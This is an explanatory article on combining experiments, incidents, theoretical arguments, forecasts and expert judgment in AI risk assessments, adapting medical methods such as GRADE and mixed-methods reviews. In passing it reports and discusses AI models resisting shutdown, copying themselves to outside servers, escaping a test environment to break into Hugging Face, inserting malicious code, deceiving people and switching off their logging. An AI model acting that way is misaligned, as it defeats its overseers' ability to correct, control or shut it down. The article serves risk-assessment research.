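# How to combine theoretical arguments, forecasts and expert judgment in AI risk assessments

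## What AI risk evidence consists of, and why methods for reviewing trials do not fit it

An AI risk assessment sets out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. AI companies write such assessments before they release a model. Regulators, government institutes and independent researchers write their own or check those the companies write. The definition of risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity comes from safety engineering, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI.

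Some of the evidence on AI risks comes from experiments. Much of the rest consists of arguments, forecasts and the probabilities that experts put on events nobody has yet seen. Weighing all of it requires an evidence synthesis, which is a review that gathers the evidence on a question by a stated method and judges what it supports as a whole. Reviewers assess each kind of evidence, called a strand, by its own method before combining it with the others. Medicine has the best-developed methods for evidence synthesis, but researchers built them around the randomised controlled trial, a study in which chance decides who gets a treatment.

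### Reviewing and averaging trials

A systematic review answers one question by a procedure that the reviewers fix in advance, so that they cannot pick the studies they like after seeing the results. The standard manual, the handbook of Cochrane, an international network of health-care reviewers, covers the steps in order. Reviewers settle the question and write down which studies will count. They search for studies and select those that meet the criteria. Then they extract each study's results, judge how much its flaws could have biased them, and combine the results across studies. *Core GRADE 1*, a guide for people who write reviews and clinical guidelines, divides the question into four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. One such question is "In adults with high blood pressure, does this drug, compared with a placebo, lower blood pressure after a year?"

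Before reviewers can combine trials, they have to express every result in the same unit, which they call an effect measure. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, divide these into ratios and differences. A risk ratio of 0.5, for instance, means that the treated group suffered the bad outcome half as often as the comparison group. A meta-analysis is then a weighted average of the effects. Cruder methods give wrong answers, as Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis* explains: lumping all the patients together as one big study breaks the randomisation, and a simple average counts every trial equally even though some are closer to the truth. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the trial's standard error, a measure of how much the result would bounce around by chance if researchers repeated the trial many times:

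pooled estimate = sum of (weight × estimate) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose three trials of a blood-pressure drug (the numbers are invented) find drops of 10, 4 and 6 points, with standard errors of 4, 1 and 2. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives 0.0625, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 1.3125. The weighted results add up to 0.625 + 4 + 1.5 = 6.125, so the pooled estimate is 6.125 ÷ 1.3125, or about 4.7 points. A simple average would give 6.7, because the noisy trial with the 10-point drop would count as much as the precise one. The pooled estimate's standard error is 1 ÷ √1.3125, or about 0.87, which is smaller than that of any single trial and gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.0 to 6.4.

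That calculation assumes that all three trials estimate a single true effect. Where the effect plausibly differs from place to place, reviewers can use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve around a mean. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that even with this model, a meta-analysis involves many judgments, and that reviewers should rerun it with different choices to see whether the finding holds.

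### How GRADE rates certainty

A precise average can still be wrong if the trials behind it were badly run, so reviewers also rate how much to trust it. The most widely used rating system in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes the GRADE working group's definition of certainty as the "extent of our confidence that the estimates of the effect are correct". Reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "moderate" means that it is probably close but could be substantially different.

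The starting level depends on study design. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens to people without assigning treatments, starts at low, because the people who chose the treatment may differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured. From there, as *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* sets out, reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

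- risk of bias, such as flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, when there are few participants or a wide confidence interval
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results probably never appeared

*Core GRADE 4* (2025) adds a practical warning sign for publication bias: a body of small studies that industry paid for.

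Reviewers can raise the rating of a well-conducted observational study if the effect is very large, if larger doses go with larger effects, or if the likely hidden differences between the groups would have shrunk the effect but it still appeared. *Efficacy and Safety of Carpal Tunnel Release*, a review of hand surgery in older patients, included only observational studies, so every outcome started with a rating of low. Its reviewers would raise an outcome's rating by one level if, for example, the improvement was consistent and at least twice the smallest change that matters to patients. They also counted their own failure to register the review in advance as a reason against upgrading.

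GRADE's basic scheme requires a study with a design and an estimated effect, although some methodologists have extended it to other kinds of evidence. Others dispute that trials should automatically outrank all other evidence.

### What speaks to the claim that AI could escape human control

Many AI risk assessments have to address the claim that AI systems could escape human control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the companies that make the most advanced models, describes this risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At least five kinds of evidence bear on this claim.

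Experiments are the kind of AI risk evidence most like medical research. A researcher can give a model a task, tell it partway through that it is about to be shut down, and count how often it interferes with the shutdown. Other researchers build "model organisms", models they train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it.

Incidents are things that went wrong outside any planned experiment. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was citing that summer's cases of AI agents escaping their environment, inserting malicious code and deceiving people as grounds for an international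 agreement.

Theoretical arguments start from general premises. One of the best known is that an agent can pursue almost any goal better while it is running than after it is switched off, so a capable agent has a reason to resist shutdown almost whatever its goal is.

The other two kinds of evidence are forecasts and expert probabilities. A forecast gives a probability or range for an outcome by a set date, with a stated rule for deciding what happened. For example, a forecast might give a 15% chance that by 31 December 2028 a developer will publicly confirm that one of its models copied itself to an outside server. A claim such as "AI will probably get out of hand" is too vague to be a forecast because nobody could mark it right or wrong.

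A single probability is enough to forecast a yes-or-no event, but forecasting a quantity requires a probability distribution, which spreads the probability over all the possible values. For the number of such confirmed cases in 2028, a distribution might put 70% on none, 20% on one and 10% on two or more. People often describe a distribution by its quantiles, the values that have a given share of the probability at or below them. If an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the year of the first confirmed case are 2027, 2031 and 2050, the expert sees a 5% chance that it comes by 2027, a 50% chance that it comes by 2031, and a 5% chance that it comes after 2050 or never.

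Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about twenty of them happen. A single event can't show whether she is well calibrated.

Expert probabilities overlap with forecasts, but many, such as a 10% chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI this century, can't be checked against a clear outcome within a useful time. Researchers collect them in surveys or, more carefully, through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities or ranges for unknown quantities. For example, an analyst might ask eight security engineers separately for their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, have each write down their reasons, show everyone the anonymous answers and let them revise.

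### Where the review steps break down

The claim "AI systems could escape human control" does not fit the four-part question used in reviews of trials. Its population includes systems that do not exist yet, and there is no comparison group because nobody can assign some worlds to develop advanced AI and others to go without it. Reviewers can still put narrower questions in the four-part form, such as whether one kind of training makes models resist shutdown more often than another. The medical methods work reasonably well for those questions, but the answers settle only part of the original claim.

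Evidence on AI risk is also harder to search for than trials, which medical databases index by study design. Arguments about AI are scattered over books, papers and forum posts, and are often stated too loosely to assess. *A call for better risk modelling*, for example, proposes turning the "vague threat models" on the forum LessWrong into formal ones. Forecasts on public websites may change from week to week, so two reviewers who search a month apart can find different evidence on the same page.

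At the extraction stage, reviewers of trials record data such as sample sizes and effect sizes, but a theoretical argument has only premises and a conclusion. Repeating the shutdown argument in ten papers does not by itself give it more support than it had in the first. Reviewers can usefully check whether an argument's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them, but GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating include neither check.

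A forecast's outcome is unknown at the time of the review, so the reviewer can't measure its error and must rely on the forecaster's record on other questions, which may be easier or have shorter horizons. Averaging forecasts with the inverse-variance weights used in meta-analysis makes things worse. Those weights make sense for trials because, as HealthKnowledge's *Interpreting meta-analyses* explains, the variance indicates how much information a trial contributes, but for a person's probability it indicates only how sure the person feels. Suppose one expert puts the chance of some event at 20%, give or take 1 percentage point, and another puts it at 5%, give or take 5. Treated as standard errors, those margins yield weights of 1 and 0.04 and a pooled figure of 19.4%. The less confident expert has almost no effect on the result, though nothing in the calculation shows that the other knew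 more.

Expert probabilities can also lead a reviewer to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain training method produces models that resist shutdown. An experiment then produces a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. Next the reviewer finds an expert who also puts the claim at 31%. If the expert started from the same 10% and has read only the same experiment, her answer adds no new evidence. A reviewer who treats it as a new finding of equal strength counts the experiment twice, multiplying the odds by four again to reach 16 to 9, or 64%. With twenty experts who have all read the same papers, the error could be far larger.

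Experiments and incidents fit the medical scheme better, but still imperfectly. A shutdown test in a laboratory is indirect evidence about a more capable model in the world. Incident counts usually lack a denominator, because nobody has counted the agents that ran without trouble. They also depend on someone disclosing the incidents, a problem similar to publication bias in drug trials. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

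Reviewers could apply GRADE to all of this evidence and defensibly rate the certainty of everything outside the laboratory "very low". The rating would be nearly useless, because careful and careless arguments would receive the same one. Readers might also think "very low" describes the risk, but very low certainty about an estimate is not evidence that the risk is low.

### Leaving the evidence out, or letting it in as narrative

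Some reviewers leave out evidence that does not fit their methods and keep to what they can measure. There is a decent case for this, since measured results can be checked and a reviewer who admits speculation may never find a place to stop. But what can be measured is an unrepresentative part of the question. Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring what models can do. They argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risk itself. A high score on a hacking test does not show how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do, so it is only one input to a risk estimate. The omission is more serious for loss of control, because a review restricted to completed studies of that outcome would find none. It could report only a lack of evidence, which a hurried reader may mistake for good news.

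Others combine the evidence in prose. They describe the arguments, mention a survey, sketch some scenarios and close with an overall impression. This keeps the reasoning visible and avoids made-up precision, which has some value when experts disagree about the basic structure of the problem. But readers cannot tell how much weight each piece of evidence carried, and another team with the same sources could reach a different impression even if neither team made an identifiable mistake. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, judge that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still of this kind. Researchers handle uncertainty implicitly, by discussing it or describing several scenarios, so the results are hard to use for ranking safety measures, setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

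### What the EU Code asks of companies

Companies now have to deal with this problem in documents that a regulator reads. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These duties cover loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

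Under that chapter, signatories must model each systemic risk (Measure 3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of its harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a number, a rating such as "moderate" or a probability distribution. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information that does not depend on any particular model. Its example methods include literature reviews, "forecasting of general trends" and expert interviews or panels, none of which is itself compulsory. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys, but they must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

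A company must take into account everything it gathers under Measure 3.1 when it models and estimates the risk. The chapter gives no rule for weighing a panel's probability against a test result. It requires model evaluations to meet a standard of rigour that includes validity and reproducibility, while Measure 3.1 requires only that the search for other information have a breadth and depth appropriate to the risk. Modelling and estimation must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The glossary names no methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on which ones would qualify.

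## Dividing the question and choosing a mixed-methods design

A panel's probability is hard to weigh against a test result, partly because the two usually concern different questions. The test measures what a model can do today, while the panel may have considered everything that could happen by 2030. Reviewers can avoid much of this trouble by splitting the broad claim into narrower questions before they search for evidence, and working out which kind of evidence could answer each one.

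Most AI risks can be assessed with five questions: whether the system can do the harmful thing, whether it would do it or someone would use it that way, what would stop it, how much harm would follow, and when it could happen. For the claim that an AI model will copy itself to a server outside its developer's control and keep running there, the second question has to be whether a model that is able to copy itself would try to, because the fact that a model without this ability never tries gives little reassurance about one that has it. For a risk of misuse, such as criminals using a model to break into hospital computers, the second question is how many people want to do this and whether they would use AI when they have other tools.

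The table below pairs each question about self-copying with evidence that could answer it and a tool for judging that evidence. GRADE has an extension for the output of mathematical models and another, GRADE-CERQual, for findings from interviews and similar research. The checklist for expert opinion comes from JBI (2024), formerly the Joanna Briggs Institute, which publishes a manual of review methods.

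| Sub-question | Kind of evidence | Appraisal tool | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model copy itself to an outside server and run there? | Tests in which researchers tell a model to do it | None generally accepted; GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating help in part | Success rate for each model and test set-up |
| Would a model that can do it try without being told to? | Experiments on behaviour | None generally accepted; GRADE's reasons help in part | Rate of attempts under stated conditions |
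| Would it try? | Theoretical arguments about what agents have reason to do | None generally accepted; check the premises and the logic | List of premises, with a judgment on each |
| What would stop it? | Tests of safeguards | None generally accepted; GRADE's reasons help in part | Share of attempts blocked |
| What would stop it? | Interviews with security staff | GRADE-CERQual | Findings, with a confidence level for each |
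| How much harm would follow? | Mathematical models of spread and damage | GRADE for modelled evidence | Probability distribution of losses |
| How much harm would follow? | Written opinions of security experts | JBI checklist for expert opinion | Summary of positions and the reasons for them |
| When could it happen? | Forecasts and expert probabilities | Track record on questions with known answers | Probability by a stated date |

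Reviewers can't average a success rate, a list of premises and the probability of an event by a given date, so they need another way to combine them. Health researchers have developed several, called mixed-methods syntheses, in which reviewers combine quantitative and qualitative evidence using a design they choose in advance.

### Compare, merge or go in sequence

JBI's *8.2 Concepts and considerations for mixed methods systematic reviews* sorts mixed-methods reviews into three main designs. In the "convergent segregated" design, reviewers synthesise each strand of evidence separately by its own method, then arrange the syntheses into a line of argument. This fits a broad question whose parts need different evidence. It is also the cautious choice. *Blood test result communication in primary care*, a plan for a review of how doctors pass on results, uses this design because its reviewers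 did not know in advance whether both kinds of evidence could answer each of their questions. Reviewers of AI risk will often be in the same position.

Reviewers often use a grid to compare the finished strands. In *Psychosocial support interventions to improve treatment outcomes for people living with tuberculosis*, the reviewers marked where the quantitative and qualitative findings supported each other (convergence), refuted each other (dissonance) or added to each other (complementarity), and where one strand had little or nothing to offer (silence). This is slightly at odds with JBI's guidance, under which strands in this design address different questions and so can neither confirm nor refute each other. In AI risk assessments, whether one strand can confirm or refute another depends on the row of the table. A high success rate in copying tests does not refute an argument that models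 would have no reason to copy themselves. But if a theoretical argument predicts that capable models will try to copy themselves under certain conditions, and no model tries when experimenters create those conditions, the result counts against the argument.

In a "convergent integrated" design, reviewers convert all the evidence to one form, either by turning text into numbers or numbers into text, and then analyse it together. This fits a single question that both kinds of evidence can answer. *Exploring the barriers and enablers experienced by people with Cystic Fibrosis* proposes this design because surveys and interviews can both show what gets in the way of maternity care. In an AI risk assessment, the question might be "Which safeguards fail when an agent leaves its test environment?", which test logs and written incident reports can both help answer. Reviewers could turn "the filter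 missed 14 of 20 attempts" into "the filter missed most attempts" and group it with incident reports that describe the same failure.

Converting numbers to text loses information, since 11 misses out of 20 would become the same sentence as 19. Converting text to numbers can be worse. In vote counting, a method that JBI describes, reviewers sort studies into positive, negative and no difference, and take the largest group as the result. A tiny study then counts as much as a large one, and ten papers that repeat one argument get ten votes. JBI accepts conversion in either direction without preferring one, and has since issued more detailed guidance on turning numbers into text.

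In a sequential design, the results of one strand shape the review of the next. Reviewers studying self-copying could start with the theoretical arguments, identify the premises they depend on, and then search for experiments that test those premises. This suits a topic where reviewers don't yet know what to look for, but a mistake in the first strand carries over into the next. If the arguments leave out some reason for a model to copy itself, the reviewers may never search for experiments on it. In a survey that JBI cites, Hong and colleagues found that 95% of 459 mixed-methods reviews synthesised their strands at the same time and only 5% one after another. JBI's guidance leaves out the sequential design because it is rare.

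The same design name can refer to different methods. Harden, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Cochrane qualitative and implementation methods group guidance paper 5*, also recommend a "sequential" approach, but they mean that reviewers synthesise each kind of evidence separately before linking them, which is close to what JBI calls convergent segregated. A plan that only names its design could therefore mislead readers, so it is safer to write out the steps.

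Keeping the strands of evidence separate is a sensible default for a risk split into five sub-questions. Reviewers can still merge evidence within a single sub-question, or use the theoretical arguments to guide the search for experiments, as long as they plan to do so from the start.

### Trials of healthy eating and what children thought of it

A review of children's diets has become the standard example of keeping strands separate and then comparing them. In *Integrating qualitative research with trials in systematic reviews*, Thomas, Harden and colleagues (2004) asked what helps and hinders healthy eating among children aged 4 to 10, focusing on fruit and vegetables. According to Harden's *Mixed-Methods Systematic Reviews*, the team and England's Department of Health, which had commissioned the work, divided the topic into four questions: what the barriers and aids to healthy eating are,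 whether programmes to promote it work, how children themselves see it, and what the findings imply for the design of new programmes.

The team found 33 trials and eight studies of children's views. Two reviewers judged each study independently, using different criteria for trials and views studies. They considered 21 of the trials reliable enough for a meta-analysis. Five of the views studies met at least nine of 12 quality criteria, and the other three met six or fewer. The team kept those three after checking that the conclusions would have been the same without them.

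On average, the programmes raised children's fruit and vegetable intake by about half a portion a day, but one raised it by nearly two portions and most by less than one. Thomas and colleagues had decided in advance to compare the results by study quality, study design, setting and type of programme, but none of these explained the variation. They concluded that the average seemed to leave out more than it captured.

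Meanwhile they analysed the children's views. Three reviewers labelled every line of the studies' findings by its meaning, which produced 36 labels, and grouped these into 12 descriptive themes (Thomas and Harden, 2008, *Methods for the thematic synthesis of qualitative research in systematic reviews*). They concluded from these themes that programmes should present fruit and vegetables as tasty and play down health, because children chose food by taste and saw health as their parents' business. The reviewers also advised against promoting fruit and vegetables in the same way, because children thought of them as quite different things.

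The team then used a grid to match these recommendations with the tested programmes. No sound trial had promoted fruit differently from vegetables, so the team reported a gap in the research. Five good trials were relevant to the advice to play down health messages, and the team could compare the effects of those that had measured the same outcome. It left out programmes that also promoted exercise, because the meta-analysis had suggested that these were a different sort of programme. Only the two trials with little or no emphasis on health had raised vegetable intake by more than 0.4 portions a day. Grouping the trials by their emphasis on health accounted for highly significant differences between them, which none of the planned categories had done.

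Two trials are weak evidence for a general rule about children, and some other feature they shared may have caused their results. Thomas and colleagues called the comparison an exercise in generating hypotheses and drew cautious conclusions. Still, the children's views gave them a specific explanation to test that the trials alone had not suggested.

The same grid would suit the question of what would stop a model from copying itself. Suppose security engineers say in interviews that monitoring fails because so many alarms are false that staff stop reading them. Reviewers could then check whether any test of a monitoring system included a person who had to respond to the alarms. If none did, the published detection rates don't cover the failure the engineers consider most likely.

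Harden and colleagues describe five linking methods. Besides the grid, these include realist synthesis, which tests theories about how a result comes about, and the logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a programme is supposed to produce its results. Glenton and colleagues used a logic model to link trials of community health workers with research on people's experiences of them. One chain ran from choosing kind and empathetic workers, to good relationships with patients, to greater use of services and better health. Threats to this chain came from the research on experiences. For example, some patients did not want to discuss sensitive matters with someone from their own neighbourhood. A logic model also suits an AI risk because the risk is a chain of steps too, although in this case a break in the chain prevents harm.

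### Designs picked late and strands that don't meet

Thomas and colleagues could not name their subgroups in advance, because they took the categories from the children's views. They had already run the meta-analysis when they sorted programmes by health message. Taking the split from separate evidence gives some protection against choosing it because it fits the results. But someone still had to judge which programmes matched the recommendation, and knowing a programme's result could sway that judgment. A team could have people who have not seen the results sort the programmes.

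Choosing the whole design after seeing the results does more damage. Suppose a team finds twelve papers arguing that models will try to copy themselves and three experiments in which no model tried. If the team combines the two strands by counting votes, 12 of 15 sources, or 80%, support the claim. If it keeps them separate, it has a theoretical argument that experiments have not so far supported. The team could defend either design in principle, so if it chooses after seeing the results, it can pick the one that gives the conclusion it wants.

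The usual safeguard is a protocol, a dated plan that the team makes public before it starts. The tuberculosis reviewers registered theirs in a public database. The plan for the review of blood test results also includes a fallback, which is to summarise the strands separately or publish two reviews if combining them proves inappropriate. For an AI risk, a protocol should at least list the sub-questions, the design and the reason for it, the appraisal tools, and what the team will do if a strand is empty. Some categories will emerge only during the work, as they did in the healthy eating review, and the team can label comparisons that use them as exploratory.

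Strands can also address different questions without the researchers noticing. Thomas and Harden had planned to sort the findings on children's views into what hinders and what helps healthy eating, but few findings addressed either directly, and they feared the synthesis would be empty. They set the review questions aside, worked out what the studies had found, and then returned to the questions.

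Two probabilities about AI risk can seem to refer to the same event when they refer to different ones. Suppose forecasters give a 15% chance that by the end of 2028 a developer will publicly confirm that one of its models copied itself to an outside server, while a panel of experts gives a 30% chance that such a copy will happen by then. Although one estimate is twice the other, they are consistent if there is an even chance that a developer would discover such a copy and confirm it in time. The panel's figure then implies a 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of public confirmation. Before comparing any strands, reviewers should write down the outcome, the kind of system, the conditions and the date for each one.

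### Tools for models, interviews and opinions

Once the strands are lined up, reviewers still have to decide how far to trust each one.

Modelled evidence is the output of a mathematical model, such as a projection of how an epidemic will spread. In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues set out an approach to assessing it that grew out of a 2017 workshop. Reviewers first describe the ideal model for their question, then compare real models with it. They then apply the GRADE headings. Risk of bias covers how credible the model is and how certain the evidence for each input is. Indirectness covers whether the inputs come from a different setting and whether the output matches the decision at hand. Reviewers must take care not to count a model twice when two teams have run it with different inputs.

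The most important rule is that the overall certainty of the inputs can't be higher than the lowest rating of any input that substantially affects the output. For example, a model of the damage from a self-copying AI might have three inputs: the number of servers it could rent (high certainty), the time it takes investigators to find it (moderate) and the share of copies that survive a coordinated shutdown (very low). If changing the survival share barely affects the estimated damage, the reviewers can disregard its rating, and the inputs' overall certainty can be moderate at most. If the estimate ranges from trivial to enormous depending on the survival share, their overall certainty can't be higher than very low.

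*Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for the European Commission, applied the rule by starting each model's rating from the lowest certainty among its main inputs. The rule would probably put most models of severe AI harm at "very low", since nearly all of them depend on some quantity that nobody has measured. But applying it also shows which quantity that is, and so what to study next. Brozek and colleagues acknowledge that many of the judgments, including how to sum up the risk of bias across several models, still lack specific criteria.

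GRADE-CERQual covers findings from reviews of qualitative research. Reviewers using it rate each finding separately, and the rating expresses how likely the finding is to be a reasonable representation of the thing studied. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, define four components:

- methodological limitations: problems in how researchers designed or ran the studies
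- coherence: how well the finding fits the data behind it
- adequacy: how rich and plentiful the data are
- relevance: how far the data apply to the setting in the review question

Reviewers using CERQual rate their confidence in a finding on the same four-step scale as GRADE's. If they conclude from two studies that staff at AI companies ignore frequent alarms, but both studies rest on a handful of interviews at one company, they should have concerns about the adequacy of the data and its relevance to other companies. A finding can receive a high confidence rating without being quantified, which makes CERQual useful for assessing AI safeguards that depend on people. Most experience with it so far comes from health and social care, and Lewin and colleagues intend it only for findings from well-conducted reviews.

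The JBI checklist for opinion has six criteria: whether the source of the opinion is clear, whether the person has standing in the field, whether the interests of the people affected are central to the opinion, whether a logical argument supports it, whether it refers to the existing literature, and whether the author defends any departure from that literature. These criteria screen out anonymous and unsupported claims. They are much less useful for choosing between two well-known researchers who argue carefully for opposite conclusions, which is the usual situation in AI risk, and none of them covers how often the expert has been right before.

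Members of the GRADE working group have proposed a useful distinction between expert evidence, which is what experts have observed or experienced, and expert opinion, which is the judgment they draw from it. "I investigated nine incidents last year, and in four of them the agent had switched off its logging" is evidence, and reviewers can collect the same information from other investigators and tally it. By contrast, "Agents will be uncontrollable within five years" is opinion. *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation*, an appraisal of guidelines on screening for scoliosis, adopts the distinction and notes that experts may be the main or only source of evidence when studies are unpublished or indirect.

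Medical guidelines often blur expert opinion and research evidence. About two thirds of the organisations that write guidelines use expert opinion, according to *The Semmelweis Framework*, but they have no agreed definition of it. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* examined 66 guidelines, of which 32 allowed expert opinion. In those 32, 448 of 1,465 recommendations rested on opinion or on a grade of evidence that included it. Half of the 32 used a grading system that puts expert opinion in the same class as weak studies, so readers can't tell from the grade whether any study supports the advice. An AI risk assessment has the same problem if it labels both a poor experiment and a panel's opinion "limited evidence".

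### AI evidence without an accepted tool

Several rows of the table still have no tool nearly as well established as GRADE. Capability tests are the most important case because companies rely on them heavily. GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating partly apply to these tests, which can be small, indirect, or among many that a company ran and did not publish. But they can also fail in ways that checklists for drug trials don't cover. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The testers may also have made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities, so that a low score reflects their effort more than what the model can do. Researchers have published checklists for AI benchmarks, but reviewers have not settled on one.

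Researchers put the dangerous trait in a model organism on purpose, so the experiment can show that the trait is possible, or that a detection method finds it, but not how often it arises in ordinary training. Incident reports resemble doctors' case reports on single patients. Reviewers can check whether a report is complete and its explanation sound, but no checklist can supply the total number of cases needed to calculate how often such incidents happen. Theoretical arguments need closer inspection than the JBI checklist's single question about logic provides. Elicited probabilities are opinions under the GRADE group's distinction, but analysts can score them, unlike most opinions, at least when the experts also answer questions with known answers.

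Until the field agrees on tools for these, reviewers can write their own criteria into the protocol, have two people apply them independently, and publish the judgments with the reasons. They should not put a GRADE label on the result, because readers would take "moderate" to mean what it means for a drug trial.

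## Reviewing theoretical arguments

JBI's checklist for expert opinion has one item on whether a logical argument supports the opinion, so it is little help in reviewing a literature made up almost entirely of arguments. Reviewers of such a literature have to find the arguments and then judge how good they are. Bioethicists have plenty of practice at finding published arguments, because doctors and regulators often have to act on them.

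### Collecting the reasons

Bioethicists disagree about whether anyone must keep supplying a drug after a trial ends if it is still helping some participants. In *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons*, Sofaer and Strech (2011) argue that reviewers should examine which reasons authors have given for the view that former participants should, or need not, get the drug, and how they have used those reasons. Reviewers would then be answering a factual question and not the ethical one.

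Strech and Sofaer, in *How to write a systematic review of reasons*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Write the factual question and the rules for which publications count.
2. Search for every publication that meets the rules, in all the fields where the question comes up.
3. Mark each passage that gives a reason, and code it.
4. Count the reasons and present them, along with the uses authors made of them.

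Reviewers use most of their judgment when coding passages. They give each passage, or "mention", a narrow label, such as "avoiding the exploitation of trial participants", and a broad one, such as "avoiding exploitation". They also record whether the author uses the reason for or against the view, and whether the author accepts it, since people often bring up a reason only to reject it.

Their own review, *Reasons Why Post-Trial Access to Trial Drugs Should, or Need not be* (2011), included 75 of 2,060 publications and sorted the reasons in them into 36 broad and 235 narrow types. No single publication mentioned more than 59 of the narrow types, and informal reviews of the subject mentioned 24 on average. Reports by prominent national bodies in the US and the UK missed whole families of reasons. The review also found that early authors commonly held that avoiding exploitation requires continued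 access, and prominent guidelines of the time assumed it, but later authors tended to reject the idea. Some of the 235 narrow types may be near-duplicates, since the count depends on how finely the reviewers split the reasons, but someone who had read only one good article would still have missed many reasons.

The method applies to AI with little change. Reviewers could ask what reasons people have given for and against the view that a capable model would try to copy itself without being told to. One passage might argue that a model with a copy elsewhere can keep pursuing its goal after a shutdown. Reviewers could label this reason narrowly as "protection against shutdown" and broadly as "useful for almost any goal". If nine more papers repeat the point, reviewers would record ten mentions of one reason.

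Sofaer and Strech were reacting to an earlier method by Laurence McCullough and colleagues, who wanted reviews to reach an ethical conclusion. McCullough's team asked whether doctors may hide medication in the food or drink of patients with mental disorders. They scored each publication 0 or 1 on five criteria: a focused question, a description of the literature search, the quality of the argument, a clear conclusion and a clear clinical application. They used the total to judge how far to trust the publication's conclusion.

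A paper with a worthless argument could score four out of five on this scale, because only one point is for the argument. That point has to cover both validity (the conclusion follows from the premises) and soundness (the argument is valid and its premises are true), and Sofaer and Strech point out that it is unclear what a valid argument with a false premise should score. Their deeper objection is that the same reasons can support several reasonable conclusions, depending on how people weigh them. A policymaker who receives only one of these conclusions can't see that the others were also reasonable.

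As they admit, their own method produces a list of 235 reasons without showing which are strong, so somebody has to pick those out afterwards.

### Whether anyone can review arguments neutrally

Birchley and Ives (2022), in *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful*, think bioethicists should stop calling reviews of arguments systematic. Reviewers of trials check each study for bias, but this check makes no sense for arguments, which are supposed to take a side. Reviewers who grade arguments will tend to find more faults in those they disagree with. Leaving out the grades doesn't make a review neutral, because someone still has to decide which reasons are similar enough to share a label. Birchley and Ives cite an experiment in which people classified acts leading to the death of a foetus as "killing" or "letting die" according to the moral beliefs they already held. They also expect policymakers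 who get a list of reasons without a verdict to assume that the most common reason is the strongest.

Some of this can be tested. Mertz, Sofaer and Strech (2014), in *Did we describe what you meant?*, sent out 64 questionnaires asking authors covered by the drug-access review whether it had labelled their passages correctly. Only 13 came back complete, covering 98 passages. The authors accepted every label on 77 passages and wanted changes to the other 21. Mertz, who had not worked on the original coding, agreed with them in 14 of those 21 cases, an error rate of 14% across all 98 passages. That rate is decent, but with so few replies it could easily be inaccurate, and it shows only that the reviewers mostly understood what they read. Another team might have understood the passages just as well and still grouped them quite differently, which is what worries Birchley and Ives.

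Sofaer and Strech's worry about counting reasons looks justified. In *Conscientious objection to participation in abortion by midwives and nurses*, Fleming, Frith and colleagues (2018) found 116 narrow reasons in ten articles, 81 for allowing such objections and 35 against. They ordered their results by count because they understood Sofaer and Strech to have elsewhere classed the most frequently mentioned reason as the strongest. But in their 2011 paper, Sofaer and Strech had proposed that reviews warn readers against making that assumption.

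The result of a count can depend on whether reviewers count reasons or mentions. One of Fleming's broad reasons, respect for moral integrity, contains five narrow reasons for allowing objections and one against, women's right of access to abortion. But the right of access accounts for 12 of the 22 mentions, so a count of mentions favors the "against" side by 12 to 10.

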